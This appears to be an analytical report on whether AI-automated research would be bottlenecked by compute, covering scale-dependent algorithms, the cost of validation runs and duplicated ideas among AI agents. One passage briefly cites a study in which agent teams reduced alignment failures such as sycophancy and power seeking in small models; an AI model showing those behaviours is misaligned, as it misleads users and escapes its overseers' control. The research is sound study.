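The Transformer is the most important scale-dependent improvement, and researchers didn't need a large run to notice it. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer cross at around 10^13 operations, which is below the smallest runs in the study, so the Transformer did better at every size they tried. In the original Transformer paper, the smaller model beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system with less than a twentieth of its training compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in that paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips.

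Barnett examined 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and a similar share with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations.

These figures cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, so they leave out failed attempts and many of the later checks at full scale. A list of successful innovations also omits any that researchers rejected because they did badly in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that would help large models even though they hurt small ones, but nobody knows how many exist. Rerunning a random sample of abandoned methods at today's scale would give a first estimate.

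The assumption that labor can't replace large runs by extrapolating from small ones looks doubtful, and the study by Gundlach and colleagues is a counterexample. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and still showed that the Transformer's curve was steeper. The experiments couldn't precisely predict the size of the frontier gain, but a lab choosing between the two designs would have needed to know only which was better. The researchers also had hindsight. Extrapolation would be much less useful for two methods with nearly equal slopes, and a lab might then have to pay for a validation run.

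Davidson has also argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He pointed out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer frontier-sized runs. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed, and that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s may be large enough to reveal compute-dependent improvements.

Barnett's data partly support this reply. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of training, the compute behind each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of AI models grew 4- to 5-fold a year. Over five years at these rates, experiments grow about 100-fold and training runs 1,000- to 3,000-fold. The experiments behind published innovations therefore became smaller relative to the models that might use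 them. This counts against the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ, that useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs. Experiments inside the companies may have followed a different trend.

Suppose the assumptions hold, and a lab's present staff finds five improvements a year with small runs. Its chips allow enough large runs to find five more a year, however many researchers it has. Small runs can reveal another 100 improvements. With ten times the labor, the lab finds 55 improvements a year for two years, and then only five. The extra labor at first makes up for the shortage of large runs and then can't, so σ falls. Doubling the chips would still double the pace, so ideas in general haven't run out.

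However, this fall results from the number of improvements the lab has already found, not from its ratio of labor to compute. With its present staff, the lab would reach the same point after 20 years, so automation only makes the fall happen sooner, though that matters a lot for a forecast. If new designs kept opening up improvements detectable in small runs, the pace would settle above five.

### Gains that need scale to be useful

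The argument so far concerns whether researchers need large runs to discover an improvement. A separate claim is that the improvement is useful only in large training runs. If so, progress can stall even when σ is high.

Cunningham and colleagues show this with two simple models. Let C be a model's capability, T the compute used to train it and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is

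C = A × T

so that an algorithm twice as good is worth the same as twice the training compute. As an extreme case of scale dependence, they propose

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² until training compute grows.

| Algorithm quality (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
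|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

σ doesn't appear in either formula, because it describes how researchers produce improvements in A. Suppose AI researchers could replace experimental compute perfectly and raised A from 1,000 to 10,000 within a week. Under the second formula, with T still at 1,000, the next model would be no more capable than the last. The AI researchers would therefore stop getting more capable, and the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion would break.

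From outside, this could look like a falling σ, since more labor no longer leads to better models. A larger training run would distinguish the two. In the last two rows of the table, T rises tenfold and no one does any new research. Capability rises tenfold under the usual formula but a hundredfold under the second, because researchers had already found better algorithms that needed the extra compute to help. If a low σ were the problem, the lab would need more compute for experiments, and a larger training run would bring only its usual benefit.

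The evidence supports a weaker claim than the second formula. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' findings as annual efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate. Forethought, using earlier figures, estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months if compute is fixed at 10^18 operations and every 7 months if compute grows as it did historically. By these estimates, fixed compute would have roughly halved the rate of progress. Even the slower rate comes mostly from one large jump, the Transformer, rather than from a steady flow of improvements.

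Part of the historical growth also involved no new discoveries. As training runs grow, the measured advantage of a Transformer over an LSTM keeps rising even if nobody improves the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers. This growth would end as soon as labs stopped enlarging their runs.

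Forecasts that attribute efficiency gains from larger scale to current research overestimate how much research achieves. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research about 1. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, as in the small-scale estimate, the return would be 0.37. This large correction applies to the return to research as a whole and would be the same at any elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ).

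Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought describes each increase in compute as unlocking a new pool of possible improvements. An explosion that began when labs could train with 10^32 operations might then draw on many algorithms that are useless at 10^27. Past progress would be weak evidence of how much those pools contain, so scale dependence is a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions.

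### Whether the bias follows from scaling

In a reply to their own model, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have developed algorithms that favor large runs because they were planning larger runs. A company short of compute has little reason to look for designs it lacks the compute to use, and no way to validate them. This would explain why there is no stock of known designs that would produce superintelligence given enough chips. Researchers held to a fixed amount of compute might instead find algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement could then continue without larger training runs.

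Economists call this directed technical change: inventors work on whatever is worthwhile given the available inputs. Davidson uses the same logic to argue for a higher σ, because researchers would reorganize their methods around abundant labor.

Some evidence supports the reply. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. That matches the frontier rate from Gundlach and colleagues, even though the target stayed fixed and the runs kept getting shorter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people deliberately optimized a small model and made training 31 times faster in about two years. Both figures measure time instead of arithmetic operations, so neither is directly comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The speedrun's gains also include faster code, and many of its techniques came from elsewhere.

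The history of the Transformer is evidence against the reply. Its inventors ran their experiments on eight chips, so they were unlikely to be searching for a design that would pay off only at today's scale. The steeper curve seems to be a property of the design. Companies' plans may still have influenced which designs they later adopted and refined, and other designs that suit small runs may have received little attention.

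Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. These would help but wouldn't settle which reading is right, because under both, algorithms from companies that were scaling should do best in large runs. The readings differ on what researchers with a fixed budget can achieve. If they keep improving small runs about as fast as companies improve large ones, the bias probably comes from the direction of the search. If they run out of improvements while groups with growing budgets keep finding them, the limit is more likely in the algorithms themselves.

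AI agents make it possible to test this directly. One set of agents could work for several months with training runs capped at 10^18 operations, about 40 minutes on one H100 chip. Another set would have a cap that rises tenfold at regular intervals. Both would start from the same program and have the same amount of labor, and the organizers would measure every resulting algorithm at every size. Much of the progress would have to come from new methods, because agents that only recalled published ones would reproduce whatever bias the field already has.

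To learn about σ as well, the organizers could give some of the capped agents ten or a hundred times as much labor and test their best ideas in runs much larger than the cap. If the extra labor helped these agents find methods that perform best at large scale, labor would be substituting for large runs. If each increase in labor helped less than a constant σ implies, and agents with a higher cap still found such methods easily, that would be evidence that σ falls, as this argument predicts.

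## What it costs to confirm a result at full size

When a method does well in small experiments, a lab still has to decide whether to use it in a final training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the small experiments don't settle the question, the lab needs a validation run, and adding researchers doesn't make that run smaller. Once AI researchers produce promising methods much faster, validation could use most of a lab's compute, and labor would become a poorer substitute for compute. How soon this happens depends on how much compute validation takes today, which the leading companies don't publish.

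### How developers divide their compute

The best-known estimate is of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI started from investor documents that listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion, and combined the two categories because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. The total was $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models.

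The other 90% included spending on experiments, synthetic data generation, and "derisking runs," which prepare for a final training run and are the closest thing to validation runs in these accounts.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed how much they spent on R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated training cost of the companies' models. Two open projects have published more detailed records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the development of Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, including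 logs of 3,534 training runs.

| Developer | Total research and development compute | Share used by final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Kyutai, Moshi | about 3 million GPU-hours | under 4% |

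The company figures are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The figures also measure dollars rather than arithmetic operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If OpenAI's other work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations instead of 9.6%.

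Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

### How much goes to large runs

None of these shares shows how much compute went to validation. With $4.5 billion, OpenAI could have run a huge number of tiny experiments or repeated all of its final runs nine times.

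The Olmo 3 record divides development compute by training stage, not by run size, so it can only show how many full-size experiments were possible. Experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage, took 2.79 million GPU-hours. The final pretraining run of the larger model took 1.05 million, so those experiments could have included at most two runs of that size. Experiments on mid-training, a shorter stage that uses selected data, took 2.42 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat a final mid-training run about 166 times. Confirming a result at full size therefore takes a lot of compute for pretraining methods but little for methods that a lab applies to an already pretrained model.

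Moshi's logs record the size of each run. Excluding the language model that Kyutai built first as a starting point, 19 runs took more than three GPU-years each (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year). They averaged about 5 GPU-years each and together used 30% of the compute. The main model's final pretraining run also took about 5 GPU-years, so Kyutai used more than a quarter of the compute on other runs at or near full size. Some of these runs tested designs that Kyutai later dropped, and others were ablations for the published paper, so at most 30% of the compute went to validation in runs of this size.

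OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a glimpse of GPU use at the frontier. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its new Astra model to more secure systems. The following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in a set of reinforcement learning workloads fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads beforehand. The period was unusual, since most Astra runs in the preceding weeks had been testing new safeguards. Experiments on large models can also be short, so that quarter may not all have gone to long runs.

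### A model of validation

A simple model shows why this missing share matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. A lab has one unit of experimental compute, which it divides between searching for new methods and validating them. The search produces √(K_search × L) methods worth adopting, so σ would be 1 if the lab did nothing else. Each adopted method also needs c units of compute for validation. If the lab adopts Y methods, then

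Y = √(K_search × L), with K_search = 1 − cY

Solving for Y gives

Y = [√(c²L² + 4L) − cL] / 2

The table uses c = 0.05, and u is the share of compute used for validation. The last column shows a CES function with equal weights, a constant σ of 0.81 and the same ceiling of 20.

| Labor (L) | Pace without validation | Pace with validation | u | σ | Pace with σ fixed at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
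| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 5% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.8 | 39% | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.3 | 96% | 0.52 | 12.3 |

The ceiling is 1/c, because even if the search took no compute at all, one unit of compute could validate only 20 methods.

To find σ, suppose labor rises by 1% and the pace by s%. Search compute equals Y²/L, so it changes by (2s − 1)%, while validation compute rises by s%. Total compute is fixed, so the two changes must cancel:

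(1 − u)(2s − 1) + us = 0, which gives s = (1 − u)/(2 − u)

It follows that (1 − s)/s, which compares the importance of compute with that of labor, equals 1/(1 − u). When labor rises by 1%, this ratio rises by u/(2 − u) percent. In the CES formula it rises by (1/σ − 1) percent. Setting the two equal gives

σ = 1 − u/2

In this model, σ really does fall as labor grows, because the lab spends more of its compute on something that labor can't replace. Ideas don't get harder to find, AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and doubling both labor and compute always doubles the pace. The only reason σ never drops below 0.5 is that compute has half the weight in the search. If compute's weight is a, then σ = 1 − (1 − a)u, so in a search that depended mostly on labor, with a at 0.2, σ could fall as low as 0.2.

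For the same ceiling, a falling σ is better for the lab than a constant one, because the lab keeps most of the benefit of easy substitution until it gets close to the ceiling. With 100 times the labor, the lab in the model works 7.8 times as fast as it would today without validation, compared with 5.6 times if σ were always 0.81.

The same pattern makes the ceiling hard to predict. A forecaster who measured σ and s at today's mix of inputs and assumed that σ would stay at 0.98 would overestimate the pace by only about 10% at 100 times the labor. A trial that gave some teams 100 times the usual labor could therefore easily fail to reveal the error. At 10,000 times the labor, the forecaster would predict a pace of about 67, more than three times the true figure.

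The share of compute that a lab now spends on validation, u, would be a better warning because it directly limits how much faster the lab can adopt methods. If the compute needed to validate each method stays the same, the lab can adopt methods at most 1/u times as fast as it does today, however it searches for them. A lab that spends 5% of its compute on validation could speed up at most about 20-fold. If all the large Moshi runs had been validation runs, the limit for that project would have been a little over threefold.

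### What changes the cost of validation

The results depend heavily on c.

| Validation compute per method (c) | Ceiling | Pace at L = 1 | Pace at L = 100 | Pace at L = 10,000 | σ at L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 78 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 19.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.78 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

If validation runs have to grow with the largest training runs, and the largest training runs grow faster than a lab's total compute, c rises. Doubling c from 0.05 to 0.1 slows the lab by 2.5% with today's labor, but by about half with 10,000 times as much labor. A higher c lowers σ even if the lab adds no labor, so that part of the fall in σ is more like an increase in the weight on compute than an effect of automation.

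Better algorithms lower c only if a lab can confirm a method on a model as capable as today's, rather than on the best model it can now train. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient. Matching today's capability then takes a tenth of the compute, so in the first case c falls to 0.005 and the ceiling rises to 200. The best model the lab can train still uses as much compute as before, so in the second case c doesn't change. The second case matches the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ. In a software intelligence explosion, however, the stock of chips is fixed, so frontier runs can't keep growing as they have in the past, and their growth would at least stop raising c.

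A lab can also test several methods in one run. OpenAI's researchers integrate their successful ideas into a core training run, so the ideas share that run's compute. Testing ten methods per validation run would cut c to a tenth, provided they all work. If each has a 90% chance of working at full size, all ten will work only 35% of the time. Otherwise the lab has to find out which ones failed, which can take a lot of compute. Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of Moshi's compute, roughly three times as much as training the final model.

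A lab also doesn't have to validate everything. Suppose a validation run uses a tenth as much compute as the final run, and the method has a one-in-five chance of failing at full size. If failure would waste 20% of the final run, the expected loss is 4% of that run's compute, less than the 10% needed for validation, so the lab should skip it. If failure would ruin the whole run, the expected loss rises to 20%, and the lab should validate. As validation became the bottleneck, labs would probably save it for the riskiest changes. The fixed c in the model therefore makes compute look harder to replace than it would be, at least for small, easily reversed changes.

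### AI researchers on the same chips

So far the model assumes that labor uses no compute, but automated researchers need chips that experiments could use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI, but not the share itself. The share can't have been more than 1% at the start, but it could now be 2% or 50%. Over the same six months, agents' token use inside the company grew only about 22-fold. Either each token now takes more compute, or the two figures cover different kinds of work.

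Suppose each unit of AI labor in the model uses i units of compute. The lab then does best by spending equal amounts on AI researchers and on search experiments, and its pace is

Y = 1/(c + 2√i)

When c is 0.05 and i is 0.0001, the pace is 14. Validation takes 71% of the compute, and search experiments and AI researchers take 14% each. If AI researchers needed one-hundredth of the compute to run, the pace would rise to only 19. Without validation, the same change would raise it from 50 to 500.

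Labs still seem to be far from this situation. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labor would be only about four times the human amount. In the illustration, this would raise validation's share from 5% to about 10% and lower σ from 0.98 to 0.95, a change too small to detect. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's compute had grown a lot too. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

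### Why scarcer large runs haven't slowed progress

In the Forethought note, Davidson considers the objection that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1% of a lab's compute, and that a lab with fixed chips can't run more of them. Davidson replies that labs could extrapolate from smaller runs. He adds that if the objection were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years as near-frontier experiments became scarcer worldwide, but it didn't.

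Recent figures support the scarcity claim for the world as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year in the compute used for training runs. At these rates, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's new chips could support falls by roughly 40 to 50% a year.

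But a lab's researchers depend on their own company's chips, and the leading companies have been getting a growing share of the supply. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI reports that it has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies spending growth of about 2.5-fold in 2025 and 3-fold in 2026. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, the figure Barnett uses, OpenAI's compute grows between 3.2- and 3.9-fold a year. If its largest runs grew as fast as the industry's, the number it had enough compute to run fell by between almost nothing and a third each year. That is a much weaker test of the skeptic's view than the global figures suggest.

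Labs also hired more researchers over the decade, which may have made up for some of the lost experiments. And part of the measured progress came from using existing algorithms at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The validation model points to a more basic weakness in the argument from history. When labor is scarce, validation takes too little compute to slow progress much. Raising c tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, slows a lab with today's labor by about 2%, too little to notice in the historical record. With 10,000 times the labor, the same change cuts the pace from 78 to 19. Davidson's argument is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments already limit progress, but it is little help in judging whether they would limit a lab with thousands of times the labor.

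### How well small runs predict large ones

The remaining argument, from extrapolation, amounts to a prediction that c will fall. In the model, σ depends only on c√L, so if labor grows 100-fold, c has to fall to a tenth of its present value to keep σ constant. If labor grows 10,000-fold, a validation run would have to be a hundredth of its present size or test a hundred times as many methods.

Researchers should still be able to find new methods without frontier-sized experiments. Barnett projects that by 2028, the median new pretraining method that needs any substantial training will take about 10^24 operations to develop, a tenth to a hundredth of what the frontier models of 2025 used. But this projection mostly leaves out later validation, so it doesn't show that labs can trust the results without large runs.

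Predictions from small training runs are most accurate when the training method stays the same and only the size changes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted performance on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth as much, though some other abilities remained hard to predict.

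Choosing between two methods takes more precision than this. If excess loss falls as T^(−0.10), a 1% error in predicting it is equivalent to a 10% error in compute. A 10% error hardly matters for planning a budget, but it is larger than the gain from many single improvements.

Chan and colleagues write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and could improve their methods with more research. As evidence that extrapolation works, they cite the studies behind Kaplan scaling and the Chinchilla rule. This evidence is mixed, because the Chinchilla study had to correct the Kaplan study. The correction used experiments much smaller than today's frontier runs, but labs had already trained large models the wrong way.

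A fair comparison also needs good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a training run, such as the learning rate. Searching for them at full size would take a lot of compute. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, showed how to scale a network so that the best learning rate and several other settings stay about the same as it gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pretraining run. Better theory thus replaced large runs, as Davidson's argument predicts, though not for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which don't transfer in this way.

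The most direct evidence on choosing between options comes from comparisons of training datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets. When they compared two datasets using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing models at one size. Their predictions did improve when they measured the probability a model gave to correct answers instead of counting how many it got right. With this measure, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the target model's compute.

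Errors of this size need not add much to the compute needed for validation. If one in five methods that looked best in small runs failed at full size, a lab would need 1.25 validation runs for each success, which raises c by only 25%. Good methods that look bad in small runs are a bigger loss, because they never reach validation. Random guessing would already be right half the time, and it is uncertain how well the 80% accuracy would hold for frontier models, which are far larger than any in *DataDecide*.

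Predicting a large model's results from small ones also depends on experience with similar models. The final run took 15.5% of all the compute Kyutai used for its language model, but only 3.9% of what it used for pretraining its main speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the years of work on scaling laws that language model developers can rely on. The speech model's developers knew less and had to do more of their experiments at scale. If AI researchers came up with a new kind of model, c would rise until labs had trained enough models of different sizes to predict the results of large ones.

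## AI researchers that have the same ideas

The third proposed reason for a falling σ is that AI researchers tend to think alike. A lab that can't run enough experiments has to find ways around the shortage, such as a small test that predicts the result of a large one, or a theory that makes a search unnecessary. Nobody knows in advance which will work, so the lab's chances depend on how many different things its researchers try. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A hundred researchers trying a hundred different things would have an 87% chance of at least one success, while a hundred copies of one model all trying the same thing would still have only a 2% chance. The copies would then be a poor substitute for compute, even if each were as good as a human researcher.

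In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls the sameness of today's AI systems a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, they would all have much the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This would lower σ only if copies repeat one another's ideas and the repetition makes labor a worse substitute for compute, not just less productive. The evidence that copies repeat ideas is fairly good, but the case that this repetition lowers σ is much weaker.

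### How much models repeat themselves

The best-known figure for how often an AI repeats its research ideas comes from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had it generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, showing it the titles of its earlier ideas and telling it not to repeat them. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were distinct. Distinct ideas became rarer as the list grew, and their number eventually leveled off.

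Expert reviewers in the same study, judging ideas one at a time, rated the model's top ideas as more novel than those of human experts. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas individually can't detect this problem. Each of a thousand ideas can be new to the literature even if they all follow a handful of templates.

The 5% figure may exaggerate the repetition. Each idea had to differ from every earlier one, so the chance of a false match grew with the list. If two different ideas had a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.8, a new idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would be wrongly counted as a duplicate 63% of the time. The study also has no human figure for comparison, since each expert wrote only one idea.

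Mixing models from different companies might not make their ideas much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

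These scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 81% of 750 answers compared time to a river. Neither study collected human answers, and many people might also choose a river. For product ideas, at least, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a model tend to produce less variety than separate people do.

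*IdeaTaste* compares the diversity of research ideas from AI models and humans. It breaks each proposal into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checks how many also appear in similar proposals. A diversity score of 100% means no overlap. Papers that human researchers published in 2026 average 86% across four fields. The table shows the averages for four of the six models, each of which wrote 300 proposals per field.

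| Model | Idea diversity when agents chose freely | Idea diversity with assigned topics and access to earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 66% |
| K2 Horizon | 53% | 81% |

Agents that chose their own topics repeated one another far more than people did. Assigning topics closed most of the gap for the best model, K2 Horizon. Almost all of its improvement came from the topics, since it reached 80% without seeing earlier proposals. Most of the six models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest models may do better.

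Greater variety did not bring the agents much closer to the ideas that people went on to publish. On average, the agents' proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as human papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised this figure only slightly before it leveled off. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the ones without a human counterpart were the least likely to succeed. A count of distinct ideas therefore overstates how many useful ones a lab has.

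### Agents working side by side

Repetition matters more if it persists once agents can run experiments and learn from the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tested this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

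Each of those nine agents had started from a different, loosely worded research direction. A second team of nine got no directions, and its agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The study measured this by sorting every idea into one of eleven families and tracking how evenly the agents spread across them. The team with directions stayed spread out, improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

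A long list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance worked much worse than loose directions. The list had too many self-training ideas, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted compute they could have moved to other ideas after early bad results.

The comparison involved one team with directions and one without. Besides adding variety, the directions may have helped by passing on the researchers' knowledge of what was worth trying.

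Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got different results with newer agents in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten alignment failures in small models. The agents converged at least as strongly as before. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But scores kept rising, and teams that explored more widely did no better. Starting the five agents from different human ideas didn't help either.

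One possible explanation is that the newer agents converged on approaches that worked. They began with a shared review of the literature, and on two of the failures they switched training methods once another method did better. Agents that all use a good approach can still vary the details, and grouping approaches into broad families misses that variation. This kind of convergence wastes little labor, unlike converging on self-training because the agents had no other ideas.

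Training models to do research could make the repetition worse. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on the results of their own experiments settled on simple ideas. The training improved their average result but not their best one, which matters most to a lab searching for a breakthrough.

### What duplication does to a measured σ

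As an illustration, suppose a model can think of 200 ideas about a problem, all equally likely, and each AI researcher proposes one at random. The expected number of distinct ideas from n researchers is

D = 200 × (1 − e^(−n/200))

So 200 researchers produce about 126 distinct ideas, and 4,000 produce nearly all 200, the same proportion that Si and colleagues found. (Real ideas aren't equally likely, so rare ones would keep turning up for longer.)

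Let the pace of progress be √(K × D), which makes the true σ between distinct ideas and compute exactly 1. An analyst who counts researchers sees n instead of D. A 1% rise in compute always raises the pace by 0.5%. Writing x for n/200, a 1% rise in headcount raises it by 0.5% × x/(e^x − 1). Compute's output elasticity is therefore (e^x − 1)/x times labor's. For each 1% of extra headcount, this ratio rises by x/(1 − e^(−x)) − 1 percent. Setting that equal to the CES formula's (1/σ − 1) percent gives

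measured σ = (1 − e^(−x))/x = D/n

The measured σ is simply the share of proposals that are distinct.

| AI researchers (n) | Distinct ideas (D) | Measured σ | Effect on pace of doubling both researchers and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.95 times |
| 200 | 126 | 0.63 | 1.65 times |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.20 | 1.42 times |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 1.41 times |

The measured σ falls sharply while the true σ stays at 1, because distinct ideas, unlike compute, have become scarce. Doubling both inputs also no longer doubles the pace (last column), which a fall in σ alone wouldn't cause. The effect should therefore be modeled through λ or as a lower count of effective labor.

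What a lab should buy depends on why its measured σ is low. A lab with 1,000 AI researchers and a measured σ of 0.20 could speed up progress without more chips for experiments, even though the low σ suggests that only more chips would help. Replacing half the researchers with copies of another model that has 200 different ideas of its own would raise the number of distinct ideas from 199 to 367 and make progress 1.36 times as fast. Doubling the chips instead would make progress 1.41 times as fast.

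This analysis assumes that the pool of ideas is fixed, but experiments may add to it, since a surprising result gives even identical researchers something new to think about. Suppose each experiment opens its own pool of 200 ideas. Duplication then depends on the number of researchers per experiment, and doubling both inputs does double the pace. In this version σ does fall as labor grows, from 0.95 with 10 researchers per experiment to 0.55 with 200 and 0.20 with 1,000. Copies would need compute because only new results could give them new ideas. This is the best case for counting sameness as a cause of falling σ, but none of these studies measured how quickly new results lead to new ideas.

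### A cap on usable research effort

Duplicated ideas are one example of a broader limit that Trammell proposes. In standard growth models, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

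His model therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results back together. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Effective research effort equals either the raw inputs or the amount that this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. Once AI does the research, three outcomes are possible:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the cap never matters and the standard forecast holds.
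- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

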